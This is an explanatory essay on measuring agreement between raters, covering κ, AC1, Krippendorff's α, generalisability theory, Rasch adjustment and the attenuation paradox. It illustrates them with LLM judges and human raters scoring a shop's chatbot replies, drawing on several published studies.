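Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) describe the most extreme case in *Reliability without Validity*. The benchmark RewardBench tests judges on pairs of replies in which one is known to be better. The standard software for loading it put the better reply first every time, so the correct label was always "A" and κ was 0 for every judge. After the researchers randomised the order, κ for their 21 judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

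### Which number to believe

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction, AC1. It has the same form as κ but a different chance term. For pass/fail marks, with q as the average of the two raters' pass rates,

pₑ = 2q(1 − q)

In table 2, q is 0.905, so pₑ is 0.172 and

AC1 = (0.85 − 0.172) / (1 − 0.172) = 0.82

For table 1, AC1 is 0.70, the same as κ. A weighted version for ordered scores is called AC2.

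*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that Gwet objects to κ because its chance term uses all the ratings. Most of those ratings were not guesses. If A and B both pass 83 replies because the policy statements are plainly right, it seems odd to treat most of those matches as luck. In simulations with two labels and several raters, AC1 also often varied less from one sample to the next than several versions of κ did, according to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026).

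The same paper reports the main objection, by Werner Vach and Oke Gerke (2023). The "chance" in these formulas is an assumption about how raters would behave, not something observed, so replacing κ with AC1 changes the quantity being measured rather than correcting κ. With two labels, AC1's chance term is largest, at 0.5, when passes and fails are equally common. It shrinks towards zero as one label becomes more common, whereas κ's chance term grows.

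This matters because a rater can get a high AC1 without reading the replies. Suppose an LLM judge passes all 100 replies in table 2 unread. It agrees with rater B on the 88 that B passed, which gives a κ of 0 and an AC1 of 0.86. That AC1 is higher than the one between raters A and B.

The low κ in table 2 is therefore informative for the shop. At least one rater failed 17 of the replies, but both raters failed only 2, and chance would have produced about one such match. If the criterion is meant to catch false policies, these results don't show whether A and B can agree on which replies contain them, because two shared fails are very little evidence. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for κ from about −0.12 to 0.39. If the shop only wanted to know how often a second opinion would change a verdict, AC1 or plain percentage agreement would be a better guide.

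The best remedy is to collect more bad replies, but that also changes κ. Take a judge that catches 80% of wrong replies and passes 90% of right ones. If half the replies are wrong, it agrees with the correct marks 85% of the time and κ is 0.70. If only 5% are wrong, agreement rises to 89.5% but κ falls to 0.39, even though the judge is equally skilled. So the shop should compare κ before and after an edit on the same replies, and it shouldn't compare its κ with one measured on somebody else's mail.

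### Two cases with LLM judges

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. For 100 research goals, three experts each compared a plan from the trained model with one from the original model, and the team checked three LLM judges against the experts' majority vote. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro matched the majority vote almost equally often (75.3% and 73.9% of the time), but their κ values were 0.44 and 0.27.

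Solving the κ formula for chance agreement gives about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Gemini-2.5-Pro's figure is probably higher because it chose the trained model more often. On the full set of machine-learning goals, it preferred that model's plans 80% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-5-Thinking. The experts preferred the trained model in 70% of their comparisons, so a judge that always picked it would have matched them about 70% of the time. The margins of error on the two κ values, about ±0.20 and ±0.23, are too wide to establish that GPT-5-Thinking is the better judge.

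The study also had experts and judges mark individual rubric items. When most experts said that a plan failed an item, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time. When most experts said that it met the item, the judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. These rates show that the judges were too strict by the experts' standard, which κ (between 0.10 and 0.25) doesn't show on its own. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it at all, while the judges had instructions to fail the item if the plan broke any of seven general guidelines.

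Agreement on rubric items can be higher than this. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a much smaller judge matched human marks on 89.3% of 664 items, with a κ of 0.76. But the human marks came from two of the paper's authors, who probably knew what each item was meant to test.

The second case concerns safety. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six LLM judges mark a chatbot's responses on six yes/no criteria. Some of the prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions, and others concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The English results for two of the criteria were:

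| Criterion | Type of prompt | Agreement among judges | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse? | Advice and decisions | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Did the chatbot refuse? | Violence and crime | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is the response safe? | Advice and decisions | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Is the response safe? | Violence and crime | 92.0% | 0.60 |

On refusals, percent agreement and α rank the two types of prompt in opposite orders. The chatbot almost never refused to give advice, so the judges could agree 99.8% of the time by answering "no" for nearly every response. The α of 0.40 depends on a handful of responses, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the judges are.

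The α of −0.04 has a different cause. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the others mostly labelled it safe. If one of six judges always answered "unsafe" and the other five always answered "safe", 10 of the 15 pairs of judges would still agree (67%), but α would be about −0.2. The low α here reflects a real dispute about what "safe" means, which AC1 would partly hide. Before blaming a low κ or α on the prevalence problem, the shop should check how often each rater used each label.

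### Why "substantial" agreement is a convention

Many papers describe κ in words using a scale by Richard Landis and Gary Koch (1977). Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary, though they thought them a useful guide.

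Papers also use the labels differently. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes κ between 0.6 and 0.8 as "moderate". *AnyGroundBench* (2026) applies the Landis and Koch labels to AC1. A medical review, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, calls this inappropriate because the two statistics aren't comparable. In table 2, applying the labels to AC1 would change "slight" agreement to "almost perfect" with the same ratings. The label for the judge that catches 80% of wrong replies would fall from "substantial" to "fair" when the shop's mail improved.

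It is better to compare an LLM judge's agreement with people to how well people agree with one another on the same outputs. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first screens judges by their correlation with human scores, then compares their κ with a human average of 0.801. It counts a judge as human-like if its κ is within one standard deviation of that average, and the judges that qualified scored between 0.781 and 0.816. Both kinds of agreement have to be measured the same way, because a judge can match an average of several people more easily than one person. Human agreement may also be too low a standard. If two contractors often disagree about whether a deadline is real, a judge that agrees with them only as often as they agree with each other is not good enough to enforce a returns policy.

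### Who is being compared

A bare statement that "agreement was 0.7" could refer to any of four comparisons.

Agreement between human raters shows whether they read a criterion the same way. It can be low even when everyone is careful. Two raters may agree that either "pass" or "fail" is reasonable for a reply, yet give it different marks because they have to choose one, a problem that *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* examines.

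Agreement between judge models shows whether the result depends on which model a team uses. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same rubric criteria for research reports, and the two agreed 78.5% of the time (κ = 0.53). Goel and colleagues found κ values of 0.37 to 0.42 between pairs of judges for research plans.

Judge-human agreement measures stakeholder alignment only when the humans are the reference panel and judge without the rubric.

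The fourth comparison is between a rater's own repeated scores. An LLM judge may give the same reply different scores on different runs, and if its scores vary, they can't reliably match another rater's. But a judge can also be consistent for bad reasons. Norman and colleagues ran judges repeatedly on pairs of chatbot replies, and one small model, Qwen 3 8B, had an α of 0.992 across its runs. In a separate check that showed each pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Much of its consistency may therefore have come from position bias rather than from the content of the replies.

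A harder test is to change the wording of a reply but not its meaning, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues did with translations and paraphrases. Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on whether advice was safe had an α of 0.46 across six languages and 0.34 across English paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini gave all the advice the same safety verdict in all six languages, so its agreement was 100%, but α is undefined when every verdict is the same.

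### What to report

Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that they rarely stated the choices a reader needs to interpret their agreement figures. They offer an eleven-point checklist. For a rubric like the shop's, its main demands come down to these:

- State the kind of score (pass/fail, ordered levels, numbers or a choice between two replies) before naming the statistic.
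- Give percentage agreement together with κ. On pass/fail marks, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's τ-b correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation are all the same number, so five matching figures are no stronger evidence than one.
- Print the full table of counts. Percentage agreement and κ stay the same if the two kinds of error trade places, so neither shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.
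- Mark κ as "not available" for a criterion on which a rater gave every reply the same mark, and print the counts.
- Say what happened to ties, unreadable answers and "cannot assess" verdicts, and how common they were.
- Say whether the figure pools all the criteria or averages them.
- With several judges, report one measure of agreement among them and a separate table of counts for each.

In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on all 14 models they scored for one attribute, but the paper gives κ as 0.00. With perfect agreement, κ is 1, or undefined if every score was the same. A reader who saw only the zero would conclude that the raters had done no better than chance.

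The treatment of ties can also distort a comparison between percentage agreement and κ. Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, have a κ of about 0.48. Their percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie, but their κ includes them. If "A", "B" and "tie" were equally common, 85% agreement on all pairs would give a κ of about 0.78, so the different treatment of ties probably explains much of the gap, which they attribute to chance agreement.

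Rao and Callison-Burch use an example with 100 verdicts to compare three ways of handling "cannot assess". Dropping every case where either side abstained leaves 70 verdicts, with 71% agreement and a κ of 0.42. Counting abstentions as fails gives 70% agreement and a κ of 0.39, and treating them as a third label gives 60% and 0.37. Dropping them gives the highest figures here, but those figures cover only the cases that both sides were willing to judge.

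Pooling marks across criteria can hide low agreement on one of them. In another of their examples, an easy criterion that most outputs meet has a κ of 0.9, and a hard one that few outputs meet has a κ of 0.2. The average κ is 0.55, but pooling all the marks gives about 0.85. The shop should therefore report agreement on "correct policy" separately, so that high agreement on tone doesn't hide any disagreement about it.

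Finally, the shop should report a confidence interval for its agreement statistic. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the statistic for each. Rao and Callison-Burch advise drawing whole replies rather than single marks, because one misreading can affect a reply's marks on several criteria. Treating those marks as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

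An adequate report of table 2 would fit in a few lines: "Two human raters marked 100 replies pass or fail on 'correct policy', with no abstentions. Both raters passed 83 replies and both failed 2. A alone passed 10, and B alone passed 5. Agreement was 85% and κ was 0.13 (95% interval from −0.12 to 0.39)."

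## Finding out where disagreement comes from

Raters A and B disagreed on 15 of the 100 replies in table 2. κ doesn't show why, and the shop needs to know before it can decide whether to edit the rubric, talk to a rater or leave the scores alone. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) distinguish disagreement caused by difficult items, raters' lasting tendencies, momentary lapses and real differences of interpretation. For tuning a rubric, it helps to split the difficult items into those where the criterion is unclear and those where a fact is missing.

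| Source of disagreement | Example at the returns desk | Can rewording the rubric remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless or random error | A rater misreads "13 days" as "30 days" | Rarely | Shorter sessions, more raters |
| Harsh or lenient raters | One rater scores every reply a point lower for tone | Partly, by describing each score | Practice rounds, statistical adjustment |
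| Ambiguous criterion | "Professional" may or may not rule out exclamation marks | Yes | Worked examples |
| Missing information | Raters can't see when the customer bought the headphones | Only by telling raters what to do without the date | Showing raters the order record |
| Real difference of judgement | One rater wants an apology, another finds it insincere | Only by taking a side | A decision by the stakeholders, or keeping both scores |

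### Generalisability theory

Classical test theory, the older approach to reliability, puts all error into a single term. Generalisability theory splits it by source, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. If every rater scores every reply once, each score has four parts:

score = overall average + output + rater + (interaction and error)

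The output part is how far the output's quality is above or below average. The rater part is the rater's general leniency or harshness. An interaction occurs when a rater reacts unusually to a particular output, for instance when a lenient rater scores one harshly because it has exclamation marks. With only one score per rater and output, an interaction looks the same as a random slip. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) therefore runs each LLM judge three times on each output.

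The variances of these parts give the reliability of an average over n raters:

σ²(outputs) / (σ²(outputs) + σ²(interaction and error)/n)

With n = 1, this is the ICC for consistency, which excludes differences in how harshly raters score. If the shop uses a fixed pass mark, the denominator also includes σ²(raters)/n.

Suppose both variances are 0.5. The result is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50 with one rater and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 0.75 with three. Reaching 0.90 would take nine raters.

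The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose any two raters' errors correlate at 0.4, as can happen with LLM judges that share a bias. The error variance of a three-rater average is then 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6/3) = 0.30, not 0.17, and the reliability is about 0.63. The shop would overestimate the reliability at about 0.88 when calculating it from the scores, because a mistake that all the raters share looks like a real difference between replies.

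In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian student essays three times each. Differences between essays and their prompts accounted for 60.2% of the variance in scores, differences in the judges' harshness for 16.7%, judges' reactions to particular essays or prompts for 15.3%, and variation between runs for 7.8%. One run of one judge ranks the essays with a reliability of 0.72, according to the formula. Averaging three runs of the same judge raises this only to 0.77, but averaging one run from each of three judges raises it to 0.89. The shop should therefore spend its budget on more judges before more runs. The averaged scores would still mainly show how other LLM judges would rank the replies. In the study, each judge's scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56.

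### Adjusting for harsh raters

In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, and Krippendorff's α was close to zero. Their scores for the teams they judged still correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Because every rater scored every submission, the differences in harshness cancelled out in comparisons between teams.

They don't cancel when raters score different outputs. If a harsh contractor marks Monday's replies and a lenient one marks Tuesday's, the chatbot will seem to improve overnight. The many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing, corrects for this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give a version that amounts to:

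log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − harshness − threshold(k)

P(k) is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next lower score. Quality describes the output, difficulty the criterion and harshness the rater. The threshold reflects how hard it is to move up to score k. For example, suppose a reply's quality exceeds the sum of a pass/fail criterion's difficulty and threshold by 1. A rater of average harshness (0) passes it with odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, a 73% chance. For a rater with a harshness of 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the chance falls to 50%.

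A program estimates all these quantities together, so a reply gets more credit for passing a harsh rater than a lenient one. This works only if the raters overlap. If the two contractors rated none of the same replies and no third rater links them, the program can't distinguish a harsh contractor from a bad batch of replies.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 15 people's ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two AI models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Harsh raters had scored one of these two, which helps explain its rise. However, many summaries had only one rater, and the researchers fitted the model separately to each source, so the adjusted scores may not share a zero point. They call the work a proof of concept, and the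 new ranking is too uncertain to replace the old one.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent, and usually that each rater's harshness stays the same. LLM judges can break the second assumption. On some of Sunkavalli's essay sets, the judges' harshness depended on how good the essay was. The judges also differed from one another far more than trained people did. On four sets of English essays, two trained human raters' average scores were about 1% of the scale apart, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33%.

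Rewording the rubric did little to close that gap. On one English set, a paraphrase reduced the spread only from 33% to 26% of the scale, although it changed which judges were harshest. Sunkavalli wrote the paraphrase to test stability, so a rubric with clearer score descriptions might do better. Correcting the scores afterwards helped more. On the Brazilian essays, subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, cut the typical error from 191 to 160 points out of 1,000. The remaining error was large, so harshness was only part of the problem.

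A Rasch model can also reveal a faulty rating scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine LLMs rate social media comments with a ten-item survey on hate speech. "Strongly agree" should be harder to reach than "agree", but on three of the items the thresholds followed no sensible order. The models still agreed well on one of these items, with an α of 0.758. If the shop found a problem like this, it could merge the score levels that raters don't use in order.

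### What divided HealthBench's physicians

Among physicians, harshness seems to matter much less. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* analyses 60,896 marks of "met" or "not met" by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each of which is one reply judged on one criterion. The physicians chose "met" for 77% of the marks and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

That implies more agreement than the 55% to 75% that HealthBench reports. The difference probably comes from the choice of statistic. HealthBench also reports the physicians' agreement as macro F1, which counts the rarer "not met" marks as heavily as the "met" marks. This ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across medical themes. Two raters who agree 78% of the time and each pass 77% of cases would have a macro F1 of about 0.69. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's LLM judge, scored 0.709 against the physicians, so it matched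 them about as well as they matched one another.

The study splits the variance in the marks into three components:

| Component | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physician (some are harsher than others) | 2.4% |
| Criterion (some are harder to meet than others) | 15.8% |
| Residual (everything else) | 81.8% |

When the study modelled disagreement directly, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. The 15.8% figure does not measure disagreement, since two physicians can agree perfectly that replies rarely meet a certain criterion.

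The study treats the whole residual as noise in how physicians judged particular cases. This overstates the noise because the model has no term for the case itself, so the residual also includes real differences between replies that both physicians recognised. For yes/no marks, the variance from disagreement is half the rate at which two raters disagree, or about 0.11 here, which is roughly 60% of the total variance of 0.18. Differences in harshness account for only 0.004 of the 0.11. This supports the study's main conclusion that the physicians mostly disagreed about particular cases and that correcting for harshness would change little.

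It is hard to predict which cases physicians will disagree on. They disagreed about as often on cases in their own specialty as on others, though the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they graded. The researchers also compared 26 medical specialties, and none of the 300 pairs differed reliably. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with more evaluative wording, but wording and length together explained only about 1.2% of the variation. Disagreement was most common on borderline replies, partly because there can't be much disagreement about a reply that nearly everyone passes.

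Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, which covered 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

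The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without. They are 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 when information is missing and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 when nothing is uncertain, which gives the ratio of 2.55. Genuine ambiguity made no detectable difference, possibly because physicians who don't know the right treatment can still agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty.

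### Editing the criterion or supplying the context

These results suggest that the shop shouldn't expect too much from editing its criteria. But the study compared 34 existing criteria without rewriting any, so it doesn't show that editing is useless. A criterion as vague as "polite and professional" may have more room to improve. Experiments that rewrite contested criteria are a better test of how much editing helps.

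Supplying context looks more promising, but the evidence for it is also indirect. Nobody added the missing facts and asked the physicians to grade again, and conversations with missing information may differ from the rest in other ways. The uncertainty tags also explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain even with the missing context supplied.

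Before adding context, the shop should check who lacked it. If the chatbot had the date of the headphones purchase, six weeks earlier, and the raters didn't, the raters need the order record. If the chatbot didn't have the date either, supplying it would make the test easier and hide whether the chatbot would ask for it. In that case, the shop should leave the conversation unchanged and add a line to the rubric saying, for example, that a reply meets "answers the question" if it asks for the purchase date or explains the 30-day limit.

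### Should disagreement be removed at all?

Some researchers think much disagreement is worth keeping. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowdworkers which medical relation a sentence expressed. The workers all chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence on using DDT against the insects that carry typhus while antibiotics were in short supply. Aroyo and Welty took the disagreement as a sign that the second sentence was vague, which a single "correct" label would have hidden.

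They also found that more detailed guidelines reduced disagreement without improving quality, because annotators had to make choices they might not believe in. Their example is a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Under one project's guidelines, annotators had to label her as located in the capital. A rubric edit can also reduce disagreement without improving quality, for instance if it forces raters to count every exclamation mark as unprofessional.

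You can keep disagreement and still remove careless raters. Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences, then looked for workers who often disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other worker. Someone with an unusual but coherent view would probably agree with a few others. The method needs many raters, though, because in their experiments the spread of answers stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence.

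Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in people's labels, for example because a text is ambiguous or several answers are right. The term excludes errors, such as lapses of attention. Plank asks researchers to publish each annotator's labels, not just the majority label. Such variation also seems common in the data that developers use to train chatbots. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples in two datasets of human preferences, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

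The opposing view is that disagreement is a problem to fix. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes a "prescriptive" approach, in which a team wants all its labels to express one chosen belief. Disagreement is then "a call to action", because either the raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. An organisation may need one standard even for a subjective question, and written guidelines at least let outsiders see which standard it chose.

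*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends choosing between these views according to the task, which seems right. Aroyo and Welty go too far when they claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". The shop's return window is 30 days however many raters think otherwise, so disagreement about "correct policy" should be corrected. Disagreement about tone may show that customers want different things. The shop can still adopt a single house style, but it should present that style as its own choice, not as what customers want.

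### Asking for reasons and grading again

Scores alone rarely show whether a disagreement comes from an error or a real difference in judgement. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked four annotators to explain their labels for 500 pairs of sentences. The annotators decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

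The researchers counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected all of their own reasons for it. By this test, 188 of the 500 items contained at least one error. Agreement (Krippendorff's α) was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that annotators still accepted as their own, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Much of the disagreement was therefore error, but items still had 1.5 different labels on average after the researchers removed the labels that annotators had rejected as their own errors. The researchers had chosen items already known to divide people, so other data may contain less real variation.

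One pair of sentences shows how hard it is to tell errors from legitimate disagreement. According to the first, a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents; according to the second, it could cost as much as $5. One annotator decided that the first made the second true, but in the second round everyone rejected the reason for that label, including the annotator who gave it. Another decided that the first made the second false and also withdrew the label, but two of the others found the reason convincing. Removing the labels that annotators withdraw can therefore discard reasons that others accept, while filtering by majority opinion can discard a view that is sound but unpopular.

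Chew and colleagues analysed the same judgements and found that some annotators were consistently stricter than others about accepting reasons, and that certain pairs accepted each other's reasons unusually often. They conclude that much of the disagreement reflects stable personal interpretations. But the data cover only four annotators, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators may also agree because they use the same shortcut.

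The shop could try this on table 2. A and B would grade the 15 disputed replies again, mixed with 15 on which they agreed so that they can't tell which are which. For each mark, they would write one sentence naming the words in the rubric and the facts about the order that they relied on. A few weeks later, they would grade the replies once more without seeing their earlier marks, and then judge all the reasons unsigned. The shop could sort the results as follows:

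- If a rater reverses a mark and rejects the old reason, it was probably a slip. If the same rater reverses many marks in the same direction, the rater's standard has probably drifted.
- If one rater accepts the other's reasons but still gives lower marks throughout, the difference is harshness, and a practice round or an adjustment should help.
- If the reasons rest on different meanings of the same word, the shop should rewrite the criterion.
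- If they rest on different guesses about a fact, such as the purchase date, the raters need that fact or a rule for cases without it.
- If both raters read the criterion the same way, know the same facts and stand by their marks, the stakeholders have to decide what the rubric should reward.

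## Why raters can agree and still be wrong

Suppose the shop follows up its disputed replies, supplies the missing purchase dates and rewrites the vague wording, until two raters give almost every reply the same score. The shop still can't tell from the scores alone whether both raters recognise a good reply or both make the same mistake.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that isn't rater noise. Validity is whether the scores support the conclusion someone draws from them. The measurement theorist Samuel Messick's standard definition concerns the "adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions" based on scores. *Theory Under Construction* explains that this makes validity a property of how people use a test's results, so nobody can declare a test valid once and for all. For example, marks for "contains a greeting" are good evidence that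 a reply greets the customer, but not that it gives the right answer.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued for a single concept of validity that covers both what scores mean and what happens when people act on them. Scores can capture too little of a quality, a fault that measurement theorists call construct underrepresentation and the US National Academies list among the major threats to validity. The greeting criterion has this fault, since there is more to good tone than a greeting. Scores can also reflect something irrelevant, as when a judge gives longer replies higher marks for tone. Neither fault lowers agreement if it affects every rater's scores in the same way.

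### How noise hides a correlation

Noise in two sets of scores makes them look less closely related than they are. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* traces the idea to Charles Spearman in 1904, and psychologists call the effect attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of reference)

The true correlation is the one that would appear if neither the rubric's scores nor the panel's grades contained noise. The formula treats each score or grade as a true value plus an independent error. These errors widen the spread of each set without changing how much the two sets vary together (their covariance). Since a correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads, the errors shrink it.

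Suppose the scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the panel's grades have a reliability of 0.5. Even if the rubric captures exactly what the panel wants, the observed correlation between the two can't be expected to exceed √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. Perfectly reliable scores would raise the limit only to √0.5 = 0.71. The shop could spend weeks rewording the rubric when the main problem is noise in the panel's grades. Averaging the grades of three panel members with independent errors would raise the limit from 0.63 to 0.77.

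In a second case, the reference is perfect and an edit makes the rubric easier to apply but moves it away from what the panel wants:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of scores | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| True correlation with the panel | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Observed correlation with the panel | 0.80 × √0.64 = 0.64 | 0.65 × √0.81 = 0.585 |

The edit raises agreement between raters but lowers their alignment with stakeholders. The extra reliability would have offset a smaller loss of alignment, and the two would have cancelled out at a true correlation of 0.71 with stakeholders' judgements. In Han and Kim's experiment with clarified clauses, agreement also rose, but alignment didn't detectably fall.

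Researchers also use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. *Effect Sizes and the Disattenuation of Correlation and Regression Coefficients* (Osborne, 2003) gives an overview of this correction. It needs care with LLM judges, because the mistakes they share increase their agreement and so inflate any reliability estimated from it. The corrected figure shows how well the judges' common opinion matches the panel's, and that common opinion may include a lot of error.

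### The attenuation paradox

In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger pointed out that making a test more reliable can lower its validity, and named this the attenuation paradox. It is a paradox because the attenuation formula seems to imply that more reliability is always better as long as the true correlation stays the same. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces the problem to work by Harold Gulliksen and Ledyard Tucker in the 1940s. Tucker imagined a test whose items were equally difficult and perfectly reliable. Anyone who passed one item would pass them all, so the only possible scores would be zero and full marks.

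Reliability here means consistency among a test's items, which correspond to a rubric's criteria, not agreement among raters. A rubric's total score can also become more reliable while tracking quality less closely. Suppose ten pass/fail checks measure one quality, which is normally distributed, and a noise-free check would pass the better half of replies. If the noise in each check varies as much as the quality, the total has a reliability of 0.83 and correlates with quality at 0.89. Without the noise, reliability rises to 1, but the correlation falls to 0.80, because every reply passes all ten checks or none and the total no longer separates a good reply from an excellent one.

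Lord (1954) replied in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* that an ordinary correlation is the wrong tool for studying the problem. The paradox still appeared with a coefficient that allows for curved relationships, but over a smaller range. Lord also thought that people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox occurs in real tests. Tucker also hesitated to apply the result. In *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Engelhard quotes Tucker's advice that it is "safer for the reliabilities to be too high".

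That is probably good advice for most rubrics, whose criteria are rarely close to perfectly reliable. The shop can also avoid the problem by making some checks harder than others. "Gives the right deadline" is easier to meet than "gives the right deadline and explains what the customer can do now", so marks would take more than two values even without noise. If the shop only wants to know whether a reply is fit to send, it doesn't need that spread and can set all its checks near the pass mark.

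### Validity without reliability?

In her 1994 article *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?*, educational measurement theorist Pamela Moss challenged the priority given to reliability. According to O'Neill (2024, *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment*), Moss was concerned with assessments such as portfolios, where each student may submit different work. Independent readers may disagree too often about such work for their scores to be used in important decisions. Giving everyone the same task makes scores more consistent, but some intellectual activities don't fit into a standard task.

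Moss's alternative comes from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Readers who know the context study the whole body of work, debate what it shows and settle on a consensus or compromise. *Theory Under Construction* notes that universities already make hiring and tenure decisions this way. Moss warned that demanding consistent independent scores can exclude what knowledgeable readers know and cut off discussion between them, but didn't want to abolish reliability.

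Mislevy (1994) says in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* that whether there can be validity without reliability depends on what reliability means. There can be if it means a correlation between raters, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion. Someone who accepts weak evidence may still be right by luck, but the conclusion isn't valid. Ten years later, Mislevy agreed that measurement specialists could learn from hermeneutics. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, also attributes some of the controversy to inconsistent definitions of reliability. *Educational Measurement* (2026) describes three theories whose different assumptions affect how they quantify reliability.

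Mislevy's distinction is useful for the reference panel. Three experienced employees could discuss 40 difficult replies and agree on a grade for each. Their discussion would produce no κ, and the most senior of them might win every argument. The shop could have a second group discuss the same replies without knowing the first group's grades. If the two groups reach different grades, the panel's consensus is weak evidence, however good the discussion was. Expert judgement needn't reduce reliability. O'Neill cites research in which college placement decisions were more reliable when teachers based them on the course they had most recently taught than when readers used conventional standardised scoring.

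### What 42 judges had in common

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement among LLM judges shows that they also agree with people. The 42 judges were 15 unmodified models and 27 variants that the researchers had trained further or given examples. They scored answers from two benchmarks built with communities in India. The health benchmark has questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The daily-life benchmark covers health, finance and everyday life in eight languages, and three people independently rated each of the 1,182 answers the study used from it.

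Five of the judges scored the daily-life benchmark on three criteria. "Task quality" has requirements that a rater can verify. The study treats the other two, "linguistic acceptability" and "hallucinations" (made-up content), as subjective. The average correlations between pairs of raters were:

| Criterion | Judge-judge | Human-human | Judge-human | Judge-human as a share of human-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
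| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did (0.356 and 0.357), but a judge and a person agreed much less than two people did. The similar figures therefore don't show that the judges could replace the people.

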